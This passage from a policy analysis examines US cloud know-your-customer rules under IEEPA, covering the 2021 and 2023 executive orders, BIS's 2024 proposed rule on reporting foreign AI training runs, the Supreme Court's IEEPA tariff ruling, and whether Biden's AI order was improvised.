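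This was a legal problem as well as a practical one, because IEEPA normally requires a foreign interest, and an American renting cloud computing has none. The government's best argument would have been that the law's record-keeping clause also covers information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the main power. That is a fair reading, but it would have used an emergency power over foreigners to justify checking the identity of millions of Americans.

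Banks also differ from cloud companies in what they can see. A bank handles the payment that may itself be part of the crime, but a cloud provider may not know what a rented server is doing, because the customer controls its operating system and software. Knowing a customer's name is therefore less useful to a cloud provider trying to spot abuse, although it can still help investigators afterwards. There is also no cloud equivalent of the international standards that make banks in most countries check their customers, so someone who wants to avoid an American provider's checks can use a foreign provider that doesn't have any.

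Cloud companies are subject to communications privacy laws. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, argued that the Stored Communications Act protects a customer's name, address, telephone number and payment details, so the government can obtain them only through legal process. It also argued that continuously logging customers' internet addresses would require a court order, and that an executive order cannot override a statute.

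SIIA was responding to the 2024 proposal, which called for reports to the government on AI training. Its argument about disclosure is weaker against the 2021 order, which left the records with the provider, but its argument about logging applies to both. The government could reply that IEEPA, also a statute, authorizes it to require records, but a court would then have to decide whether that general power overrides a more specific privacy law.

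### An advance notice but no rule

The 180 days ran out on 18 July 2021. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *DOC Publishes IaaS Cybersecurity ANPRM* (2021), Commerce sent its first document to the White House for review on 6 August. Reviewers approved it on 13 September, and Commerce published it on 24 September, 68 days after the deadline.

Even then, Commerce issued only an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks questions before drafting a rule, although Trump had ordered the department to propose actual regulations. The notice had 15 numbered questions, many with several parts, on topics such as what providers already knew about their customers, how they detected false documents, and whether the rules should cover their foreign subsidiaries. Commerce gave the public until 25 October to reply.

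It received 21 comments, which the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised in its 2024 notice. They were not uniformly hostile. Many commenters supported record-keeping across a wide range of products, and they generally supported verifying all prospective customers. The main objections were about cost, effectiveness and scope:

- Most commenters expected the rules to be a burden, and were concerned that compliance would cost a lot. Providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, but collected no standard set of information beyond that.
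- Some thought the rules would fail because skilled attackers would get around identity checks.
- Some wanted each provider to design checks according to its own risks, and others wanted the rules to cover only the products that attackers used most.
- Several raised privacy laws in the European Union and California. Some worried about harming negotiations over the flow of data between the United States and other countries.
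- Some warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Others suggested using Commerce's existing powers over technology transactions, or the Treasury's sanctions procedures.

The objection about skilled attackers is probably the most damaging, because they were the people the order was meant to catch. Checks can still hinder them, since forging documents takes time and money and can leave evidence. But the objection suggests that honest customers would bear much of the burden. Commerce seemed aware of this, and asked whether it should put more emphasis on continuing checks than on checks at account opening.

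Commenters also disagreed about the definitions. Many wanted a broad definition of a US provider so that the rules would catch as much malicious activity as possible. Others feared that a broad definition would cover companies that sold only finished software or development tools over the internet. Those who discussed foreign subsidiaries argued that including them would go beyond Trump's order.

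Commerce had still not proposed a rule when Biden signed the 2023 order, more than 27 months after the deadline for a proposal. Providers therefore had no duty under the 2021 order to verify anyone's identity, and Commerce could not impose special measures because they depended on final identity rules. Nobody outside the government could force the department to act, since Trump's order included the standard clause that it creates no enforceable rights. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 that included the new provisions on AI.

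### What the tariff ruling means for record-keeping

Any binding cloud rule must now be consistent with *Learning Resources*, in which the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the law's main grant of power. The majority answered that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax, and that none of the provision's other verbs lets a president raise revenue. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a separate opinion that the provision's nine verbs and eleven objects can be combined in 99 ways, and that tariffs would be the only combination to raise money.

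This reasoning does little to weaken the legal basis for record-keeping duties. The government inferred the tariff power from a general verb, but Congress expressly gave the president power to require records and reports. The majority also described the listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company that rents servers to foreign customers fits the second description well.

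The ruling does not approve such duties either. The Supreme Court said it was not setting out the "metes and bounds" of the power to regulate imports, and record-keeping was not at issue. The Court's close attention to IEEPA's wording suggests that officials should not rely on the law's breadth to justify a new requirement. For example, if Commerce charged providers a fee for each foreign account to fund the programme, the fee would probably be unlawful. Checks on American customers would be easier to defend than a fee, but harder to defend than checks on foreign customers.

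The major questions doctrine is a smaller threat than it may seem. Rozenshtein wrote that the Court had used it against the tariffs, but the Congressional Research Service points out that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of Roberts's opinion, so it is not binding. Kagan and two others in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary. Roberts's reasoning could still influence lower courts, because it rejects any exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes and, at least for tariffs, for foreign affairs.

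A major-questions challenge to the identity checks would be much weaker than the one against the tariffs. Roberts stressed that taxation is a core power of Congress, that the government expected the tariffs to reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, and that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's almost 50 years. Record-keeping, by contrast, has long been a routine part of sanctions under IEEPA. A challenger's best reply would be that the cloud order was new because it required a whole industry to investigate customers who were not under sanctions.

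The government argued that courts cannot review the emergency itself, and the justices did not decide that question. This matters for cloud rules because IEEPA lets the president act only against the threat he has declared. Identity checks on people who rent servers clearly relate to an emergency over cyberattacks, since attackers rent those servers. Requirements to find out which customers are training AI models relate to it less directly.

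## From verifying cloud customers to reporting AI training

In October 2023, Biden ordered the Commerce Department to write a second set of cloud rules, and his order reused definitions from the 2021 cloud order that called for the first set. Section 3 of the 2023 order takes its definitions of a foreign person, an IaaS product, a US IaaS product, a US IaaS provider and an IaaS account from section 5 of the 2021 order. The only new cloud term it defines is "foreign reseller".

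Biden also relied on the cyber emergency that Obama had declared in 2015, finding in subsection 4.2(c) that "additional steps must be taken" to deal with it. In the letter to the Speaker that IEEPA required, the White House cited "developments in associated technologies" as well. The House referred the letter to its Committee on Foreign Affairs as a further step in that emergency.

### Why a model had to be a hacking risk

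Biden tied AI training to an emergency over cyberattacks by limiting the reports to large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity" (covered models, for short). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later explained that foreign hackers could rent computing power, train a large model on it, and use the model to assist or automate their attacks. The 2021 order addressed a simpler worry, that hackers would attack directly from rented servers.

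The words "potential" and "could" make this a weak filter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that BIS's proposed definition could capture all sufficiently large models. Any model that writes fluent English could help someone compose a deceptive email, and the definition lists such deception among the relevant uses, along with finding software flaws, overloading websites, choosing targets and spreading disinformation. Of these uses, disinformation fits worst, because a false news story does not compromise a computer system or the information on it.

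Subsection (c) also lacks the lower threshold of 10²³ operations that subsection (a) sets for models trained mainly on biological data, probably because subsection (c) is tied to hacking and a pathogen is not a cyberattack. A foreign customer could have used 5 × 10²⁴ operations on American servers to train a model of dangerous viruses, and the provider would not have had to report it under the interim test.

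The link is defensible in court, though it would be easier to defend for a report about customers tied to hostile states than for one about every foreign customer. A judge might ask whether hackers train models of this size at all. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to about $139 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A hacker who rents a server under a false name and deletes it within a week doesn't have that much money. A government might, and Obama had used this same emergency to sanction Russian intelligence agencies.

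### What subsections (c) to (e) added

Subsection (c) required a report on a foreign training run to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Foreign resellers would have to report the same facts to their American provider, which would pass them to Commerce.

Under the interim test, a model had to meet both the 10²⁶ threshold and the threshold for clusters in a single data centre. One reason for combining them may be that a cloud provider knows much more about its own clusters than about its customers' models. But a customer could avoid the test by dividing the run between two data centres, each with half the threshold capacity, so that neither cluster would count. Although training across distant sites is slower and technically harder, a customer that had $139 million to spend and wanted to hide its work might do it anyway.

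Subsection (d) calls for rules under which foreign resellers verify the identity of everyone abroad who opens an account with them, and it does not mention AI models. Arnold & Porter described this as one step further than the 2021 order, which had not specifically addressed verification by foreign resellers. The subsection's list of records closely follows section 1 of that order. Commerce was already to propose a rule under the 2021 order for both providers and resellers, according to an entry from the US cybersecurity strategy's implementation plan reproduced by Cyber Policy Portal. Biden seems to have used the AI order to repair the anti-hacking programme because that was the order he was signing.

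Subsection (e) gives the Secretary of Commerce the president's IEEPA powers and explicitly lets the Secretary make American providers demand verifications from their resellers. Commerce cannot easily punish a reseller in another country, but it can punish the American company that supplies the reseller, and that company can cut the reseller off.

### One draft for two orders

BIS filed its proposed rule on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline for subsection (c), and the Federal Register published it the following Monday. It also covered the reseller checks, which were not due until April, and the original identity checks, which Commerce should have proposed by July 2021. Friedman (2024), in *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers*, called the proposal "long-awaited".

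Most of the draft carries out Trump's order, and a smaller part carries out Biden's:

| Part of the proposed rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Providers verify their own foreign customers and keep records | 2021 order, section 1 |
| Commerce may exempt providers with good security practices | 2021 order, section 1 |
| Commerce may restrict accounts linked to cyberattacks ("special measures") | 2021 order, section 2 |
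| Foreign resellers verify their customers | 2023 order, 4.2(d) |
| Commerce may exempt providers with respect to particular resellers | 2023 order, 4.2(d) |
| Providers and resellers report foreign training runs | 2023 order, 4.2(c) |
| Commerce sets the technical conditions for covered models | 2023 order, 4.2(c) |

BIS put all of this in part 7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which already contained Commerce's rules on foreign risks in the communications supply chain, issued under a 2019 order. The draft's list of legal authorities includes the 2019 and 2021 orders and the two emergency statutes but omits the 2023 order, although the preamble discusses it at length. The omission may have been an oversight, but it suggests that BIS regarded the AI reports largely as an addition to an existing scheme.

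### The customer identification programme

Each US provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme. BIS counted American resellers as providers but left out the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as commenters had asked in 2021. It read "infrastructure" broadly enough to include services that store copies of websites close to their readers, hide a user's internet address, or translate domain names into numerical addresses. The rule did not cover companies that only register domain names.

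The provider first had to find out whether an applicant and its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. If all of them were US persons, the rest of the rule did not apply. Otherwise the provider had to collect every detail listed in the 2021 order except the national identification number, and also find out where the customer would use the service. BIS dropped the identification number because public comments had persuaded it that checking such numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

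The provider then had to verify the foreign customer's identity before opening the account. It could choose its own method, with or without documents, so long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its programme had to set out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account because the checks had failed. The provider had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and limit access to employees with a need to know.

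Foreign resellers would need programmes that met the same standards. An American provider that learned a reseller was not meeting them would have to act, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

Once a year, the provider had to certify to BIS that its programme was up to date. On the certification form, it had to list its foreign resellers, the number of foreign accounts with unverified holders, and the tools it used to detect cyberattacks and covered training runs. BIS could also inspect a programme or request an audit.

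A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse. BIS would consider, among other things, whether the provider shared threat data with other companies and voluntarily helped police investigations. An exempt provider would still have had to report the training of large foreign models to BIS.

The special measures were based on the 2021 order and could last up to 365 days unless Commerce renewed them. BIS seems not to have settled when they would begin, since the preamble says 30 days and the regulation says 180. The trigger was cyberattacks, so training a covered model would not by itself have justified a special measure. The closest the draft comes to a power to stop a training run is the option BIS reserved to review a provider's transactions under the older supply-chain rules in part 7, which allow Commerce to prohibit some transactions.

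Trump's 2021 order did not mention penalties, so BIS wrote IEEPA's penalties into the draft. The maximum civil penalty for failing to report the $139 million training run above would be about $278 million.

### What the training report contained

The duty to report depended on "knowledge", a term that BIS took from its export rules. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. The provider had 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to file a report.

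Biden had required only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. BIS added the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of AI chip, and how the trained weights would be stored and protected. It also asked about any security breach in the past four years that had exposed model weights or source code. The provider had to answer BIS's follow-up questions within 15 days, and these could be as open-ended as the questions BIS proposed eight months later for American developers.

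Unlike those developers, foreign customers did not have to disclose red-team results. This makes sense because the report was to come from the cloud provider, which has no test results for its customer's model. The provider would have had to ask the customer even for the details about weights and past breaches.

BIS gave four examples of transactions that a provider would have to report. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on an American provider's computers. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. In the third, a model seems not capable enough to be covered until changes during training make it more capable. In the last, an American company trains a covered model for a foreign client on equipment housed in someone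 else's building, and BIS makes the company doing the training responsible for reporting it.

BIS left the threshold number of operations out of the draft. It planned to publish technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed, which would have let it change the threshold without redoing the whole rule. Providers therefore had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing which models it would cover.

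### A Brazilian company, a reseller in Singapore and a cluster in Texas

Suppose the rule is final and BIS has kept the order's interim test. On 1 March a Brazilian company signs a contract with a Singapore reseller that has an account with an American provider. The company wants to train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations on the provider's cluster in Texas, which has a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% utilisation the run takes about 87 days, from 8 March to 3 June.

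| Who | Must learn | Must record | Must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian company | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing to the US government, but the reseller will refuse the account without its details |
| Singapore reseller | Who the company and its main owners are, and whether the run is covered | Identity evidence, payment details and internet addresses | The run, to the American provider, by 16 March |
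| American provider | Who the reseller is, and whether it carries out its checks | Its own records on the reseller, and a copy of the reseller's programme | The reseller's report, to BIS, by 31 March |

BIS could receive the report more than three weeks after training began. It would then know who was training the model, which chips they were using and when the training was due to end, but the reporting provisions would not let it stop the training.

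The timetable does not work if the Brazilian company hides the size of its project. If the reseller discovers the truth on 20 April, it has until 5 May to tell the provider, but the provider's own deadline, 30 days after the transaction, passed on 31 March. BIS would have been very unlikely to punish a provider for this, and could have fixed the drafting in the final rule.

A bigger problem is that a second reseller in the chain might not have to check anyone. For example, the Singapore company could rent to a reseller in Dubai, which rents to the Brazilian company. The preamble describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider, and the Dubai company has none. But the regulation refers only to an "account", which could include one with the Singapore reseller.

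### Objections and replies

**Privacy.** i2Coalition told Commerce that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm internet users across the world who value the security of their personal and commercial information. A provider that must store identity papers and payment details becomes a more attractive target for thieves. BIS responded by requiring safeguards such as encryption and asking whether providers should securely delete the data they had gathered on customers who turned out to be American. SIIA's argument from the Stored Communications Act applied more strongly to the training reports than to the identity records, because the reports would have gone straight to the government.

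BIS estimated that the annual cost to industry would be between $270,672 and $171.7 million, a range too wide to be much help. It assumed about 25 affected companies for the low figure and 1,837 for the high one, which added every American telecommunications reseller in a census count because BIS didn't know how many sell cloud services. BIS allowed 20 minutes, or about $39, to check each new foreign account, and assumed at the low end that a provider opens 100 of these a year. It also believed that four large companies dominate the market. If one of them opened 500,000 foreign accounts a year, its checks alone would cost about $19.5 million. BIS's estimate of the government's own costs is no more reliable. Its stated inputs for reviewing 500 notifications multiply to $1,023,000, but it printed $409,200.

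BIS lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. The AI reports probably made up a small part of the scheme's cost because few customers train models of that size. Still, BIS's estimate of 20 minutes per report looks low for a form with questions about a foreign company's security breaches over four years.

SIIA supported the aim of the rule but expected it to make American cloud companies less competitive abroad. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called customer identification an important step "despite its limitations", but advised BIS to delay the AI monitoring until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Their advice is reasonable, since the United States loses both revenue and information when a customer moves to a foreign cloud. But in early 2024 very few companies anywhere could have rented out the roughly 100,000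 leading chips needed for a cluster at the threshold. For the largest training runs, the United States could therefore act before its allies, at least for a while, with little risk of losing customers. Ordinary customers who disliked the identity checks had many more alternatives.

BIS's rule on beneficial owners would close much of the gap that the 2021 order left for foreign-owned Delaware companies, by requiring providers to verify any foreigner who owned or controlled the company. The reports also covered training "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, so a provider that knew an American subsidiary was training a model for its foreign parent would have to report it. Someone could still hide foreign control by paying an American to pose as the owner, or by dividing the company among five foreigners with 20% each and claiming that none of them was in charge. In *Comments to the Department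 of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF agreed with the government's goal but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective.

**Limited sight.** The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that providers themselves would be responsible for deciding whether a customer might be training a covered model. Although a provider usually can't see a customer's software, it knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, which sets an upper limit:

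maximum operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

Running at 10¹⁵ operations per second for 60 days, 20,000 chips can perform at most about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. A customer with noticeably fewer chips or less time cannot reach the general threshold, so a provider could rule out nearly all of its customers from billing records alone. The records are less useful for the handful of very large accounts that remain, because a company that rents 50,000 chips may be training a model, running a finished one for millions of users, or simulating the climate. The provider would have to ask these customers what they are using the chips for, and an honest customer would tell it.

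A customer who splits one training run across several providers defeats this method, because each provider sees only part of the run. BIS would have had a better chance of noticing, but only if the parts were large enough for someone to report.

### A proposal with no final rule

BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and is not known to have issued a final version. In April 2026 the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still showed the close of comments as the latest event. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. American cloud providers therefore still have no duty under either order to verify a foreign customer or report a training run.

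In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the AI reports, but left his own 2021 order in place. BIS could therefore still finalize the draft's identity checks. It might argue that the 2021 order's broad grant of powers is enough to require the AI reports too, but that order never mentions AI and does not require providers to send the government routine reports about customers.

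The rule's dormancy is also consistent with Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which found the agency relatively inactive for most of the first 18 months of Trump's second term, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

### Later attempts to close the gap

The underlying problem grew more important as the United States restricted exports of AI chips. Export controls apply when someone ships a chip abroad, but a Chinese company can rent the same chip over the internet without ever receiving it.

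In May 2025 BIS tried to cover part of this gap with guidance on its existing export rules. It warned that a company might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, or to support the training itself, if it knew the model was for a party based in China or another arms-embargoed country and would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance applied to far fewer customers than the 2024 draft and created no general duty to report. Unlike the draft's reporting rules, however, a licence requirement could prevent a training run.

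BIS announced the guidance alongside a decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control on advanced chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress reject new regulations. Pillsbury considers the Diffusion Rule still legally in effect. The cloud proposal has weaker legal standing because it never took effect, and BIS can leave it unfinished without an announcement.

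VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by an identity-checking vendor, reports that by January 2026 BIS had made know-your-customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips. A licence condition is easier to enforce than a general rule because buyers must accept it to get the chips. It doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States, such as those in the Texas cluster.

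Members of Congress have tried two other approaches. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in September 2024 but not the Senate, would have let BIS control foreigners' remote use of a chip much as it controls exports. A House bill drafted in January 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) is closer to the 2024 proposal. It would have Commerce require US IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers and determine whether "specified foreign entities" are using American data centres to train AI models. Because the duty would be in a statute about AI training, Commerce would no longer have to justify it by connecting language models to hacking.

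## Improvisation or preparation?

Congress could write a cloud-reporting duty designed for AI, as the 2026 House bill would do, but in 2023 Biden's officials assembled one from older laws. Observers disagreed about the result. In IEEE Spectrum's *What You Need to Know About Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023), Lee Tiedrich, who studies AI policy at Duke University, called the order a "creative" package that worked within what the executive branch could do. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told lawmakers that the administration had rushed to regulate without a distinct delegation of power from Congress, according to The Washington Times (2024). They could both be describing improvisation, though only Tiedrich approved of it.

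Officials can reasonably be said to improvise when they adapt a tool made for another purpose, do so under time pressure, and have no earlier plan to use it that way. An earlier document proposing the same use would therefore be evidence against improvisation, and stronger evidence if it came from the government itself.

The first two conditions clearly hold. Congress wrote the DPA and IEEPA for other purposes, and the pressure is well documented. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what AI could do, according to *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a profile in Wired. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace", and Biden thought the government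 had been late to address the risks of social media (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*).

The third condition is harder to judge because officials needed a legal power, an idea of how to use it, and staff and procedures to carry it out. They could have had any of these ready without the others.

### An early proposal to use the survey power

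The legal power existed long before 2023, and at least one person had publicly suggested using it on AI. In CSET's April 2021 paper on the DPA, James Baker wrote that the government could use section 705 to collect information about AI research and to forecast milestones and coming breakthroughs. He thought section 705 might become as important for AI as the government's power to make companies fill its orders first.

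Baker expected "challenge and controversy" if officials used section 705 on commercial AI and social media companies, many of which had never belonged to the defense establishment. He wanted the government to decide in advance what extra safeguards companies should have and how far officials should inquire into private AI research. There is no public sign that the government debated these questions before October 2023.

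His proposal was also narrower than Biden's order. Baker wanted to track technical progress and find American companies that could make goods then produced only abroad, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. His discussion of section 705 does not mention safety test results.

Some White House officials probably knew the paper. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). But no public record shows that either man planned at that time to use section 705 on AI developers.

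They did share an interest in computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that he and others joined the administration convinced of its importance, and spent 2021 and 2022 putting chip export controls in place. BIS issued those controls on 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The order's use of operation counts and cluster measurements therefore came from an approach officials had already used against China.

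### Who proposed watching large training runs

Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government. His testimony to Congress in 2023 shows the proposal developing over a few months. On 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, he suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for, but he did not mention the DPA.

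Six weeks later, in testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee on 19 April 2023, Matheny recommended using the Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. He also wanted the Defense Department to require know-your-customer checks in its contracts with cloud providers. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), his testimony to a House committee on 22 June, he proposed extending these checks to all federal cloud contracts. On 19 September, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in the White House, went further in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), asking for security requirements and independent reviews as well as reports.

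| | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | The 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of cluster to report | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 1,000 AI chips | For example, over 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 leading chips |
| Size of training run covered | Over 10²⁷ "bit operations" | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
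| Cloud customers to check or report | All who train large models | All who train large models | Anyone whose very large computation may be training a powerful AI | Foreign customers |
| Legal route for cloud checks | Defense Department contracts | Federal contracts | Not specified | IEEPA |

Matheny's April and June figures for training runs may be closer than they look. The 2022 export rules for chips measured performance by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. If Matheny counted the same way, his April figure of 10²⁷ bit operations equals about 6 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers, a little below his June threshold.

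In September 2023 the news site Semafor reported that the White House was considering a rule that would require cloud companies to report large purchases of computing power. Semafor named Microsoft and OpenAI, along with RAND, as supporters of know-your-customer checks. Microsoft had proposed these checks in a policy document on governing AI, but acknowledged that someone still had to decide who should collect and keep the data.

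The best-known academic version came later, in October 2023, when Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that providers identify customers training the most advanced models and report them to the government. They explained the scheme in more detail than the congressional testimony had, but Semafor had already described a similar provision in the draft order. The White House therefore cannot have first got the idea from their paper, although they may have shared their arguments with officials earlier.

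The date drafting began is not public. Matheny's April and June proposals were on record before the White House said on 21 July that it was developing an executive order, and Alstott's came after. The idea of reporting large training runs was thus available when officials needed it, but it was only months old. The customer checks came from the 2021 cloud order, which was not about AI.

### RAND's part in the drafting

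How much of the order RAND wrote is disputed. The fullest account in a public official document is partisan. It is a letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz cites Politico's reporting from December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The letter also says that Matheny acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, while a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

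Both accounts can be true, since an initial recommendation can take the form of draft text. The public testimony is firmer evidence of influence than either account, because in it RAND recommended the DPA, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reports on clusters before all three appeared in the order.

But Cruz goes too far in claiming that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted developers to maintain responsible security procedures, whereas subsection 4.2(a) made them describe whatever procedures they had. He also wanted independent assessments at several stages, with the power to hold back a model until its developer had fixed any problems, but Biden's order contains no such power.

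Cruz was also worried about RAND's funding. His letter says that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, gave RAND $16 million in 2023. The foundation's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies. The reporting duties are weak evidence for this, because they applied only to the largest developers. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

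Matheny's and Alstott's careers matter more than the funding in judging whether the order was improvised. Both had worked in the White House on technology and national security, and knew which kinds of proposal it could carry out quickly. Much of the preparation for the order took place outside the government, among people who had recently left it.

Biden's officials emphasise how involved he was. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the drafting, including two Cabinet discussions and two sessions of his science advisory council. On 26 October he went through the order with aides for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. The order was prepared hurriedly by the standards of federal rule-making, but not at the last minute.

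### What BIS could use at once

BIS already used the survey procedures for its industrial studies, so they needed almost no preparation. It issued its AI survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, which was too little time to set up a new agency or even complete an ordinary rulemaking.

BIS had less experience with AI. According to CSET, the bureau had not published an assessment of the American AI industry since 1994. Staff who were good at industrial surveys would not necessarily know whether a developer had properly tested whether its model could help with biological weapons.

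The agency also lacked a settled way to protect these sensitive answers. Baker had suggested in 2021 that Congress or the president might set cybersecurity standards for surveys under the DPA. In September 2024, eight months after sending out the AI survey, BIS was still asking the public how it should collect and store the reports. That is fairly good evidence of improvisation, because Baker had already pointed out the problem.

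The cloud programme had no working procedures to reuse because Commerce had not yet proposed the rules that the 2021 order required. But the long draft that BIS filed in January 2024 was probably based partly on work done before October 2023, since few agencies could write a complete customer identification programme in 88 days.

In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview, Buchanan said the administration had completed all of the order's required actions on time. Meeting the deadlines is limited evidence of readiness, because Biden had asked Commerce only to propose the cloud rules. Officials could do that without having anyone ready to receive a report.

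### Powers that Biden did not use

Export controls were the most forceful alternative. BIS could use them to stop a transfer of chips or technology, and it already had staff to process licences. But a developer who trains a model in the United States and keeps it there normally exports nothing. Open-source software was another gap. Massey (2025) points out in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that people can share it without the kind of transaction on which investment controls depend. Export rules also generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. Export controls could have restricted some foreign access to American models, but officials would not have learned from them what most domestic developers were building.

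The Commerce Department's information-technology supply-chain rules, based on a 2019 order under IEEPA, let the department block or set conditions on certain transactions involving technology from companies tied to foreign adversaries. Commerce could have used these rules against a Chinese cloud service operating in the United States, but they were poorly suited to an American company's own safety tests or to a Brazilian customer using an American cloud.

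The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a better power for questioning companies, because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order them to file special reports on their business. On 25 January 2024, the day before BIS issued its survey, the commission used this power to question five companies about investments and partnerships in AI. It could also have asked about harm to consumers. But the FTC's main concerns are competition and consumer protection, and its commissioners vote on what to investigate. Biden could encourage the independent commission to act, but he could not direct its questions as he could the Commerce Secretary's.

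Voluntary commitments like those of July 2023 were the quickest option. Nobody could enforce them, but they could give officials closer access to a model than subsection 4.2(a), which gave them the developer's account of its tests. Buchanan explained in the CSIS interview that by December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute run its own tests on models before release.

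A new statute could have done the most. Congress could have created the licences that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, paid for expert staff, and covered American cloud customers without relying on emergency powers. But Biden could not pass a statute himself, and waiting for Congress would have left him without compulsory reports indefinitely.

Matheny had suggested another route, through federal contracts. The largest cloud companies all sell to the government, so a contract term could have required them to check every customer training a large model, including Americans. The term would not have bound providers without federal contracts. It would also have carried legal risk, since courts had blocked Biden's attempt to use contracts to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19.

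The DPA and IEEPA had clear advantages over these options, though they also had their own limits. Both carried penalties and covered companies that did not volunteer, and the president could direct the officials who used them.

### Did the powers shape the policy?

One explanation of the order is that officials started with broader aims and narrowed them to fit the available laws. Biden required reports instead of licences, covered foreign cloud customers but not American ones, and imposed duties for security but not for consumer harm. Each choice matches a limit of the DPA or IEEPA.

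The rival explanation is that officials never wanted to do more. Buchanan told CSIS that the administration had "really tried to take a light touch on AI, including in the executive order". He argued that safety standards had helped railways and aviation develop faster, and that most such standards for AI could be voluntary.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because officials rarely draft measures their lawyers say are impossible. An order's stated reasons don't settle the matter either. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan, observed about the 2022 chip controls that officials must state the justifications a legal authority requires, but need not state every reason they had. If the available powers shaped the order, there should be signs that officials wanted to do more than the law allowed, whereas if they wanted only what the order contains, they should have left some of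 their lawful powers unused.

**Reports and licences.** The evidence here modestly favours the rival view. Alstott asked for a power to hold back unsafe models, but he was outside the government, and no official is on record as seeking licensing in 2023. Officials also used less power than section 705 allowed. BIS sent a questionnaire, though the section permits inspections and sworn testimony. The order's threshold for clusters was about ten times Alstott's and a hundred times Matheny's, but the DPA didn't require one so high.

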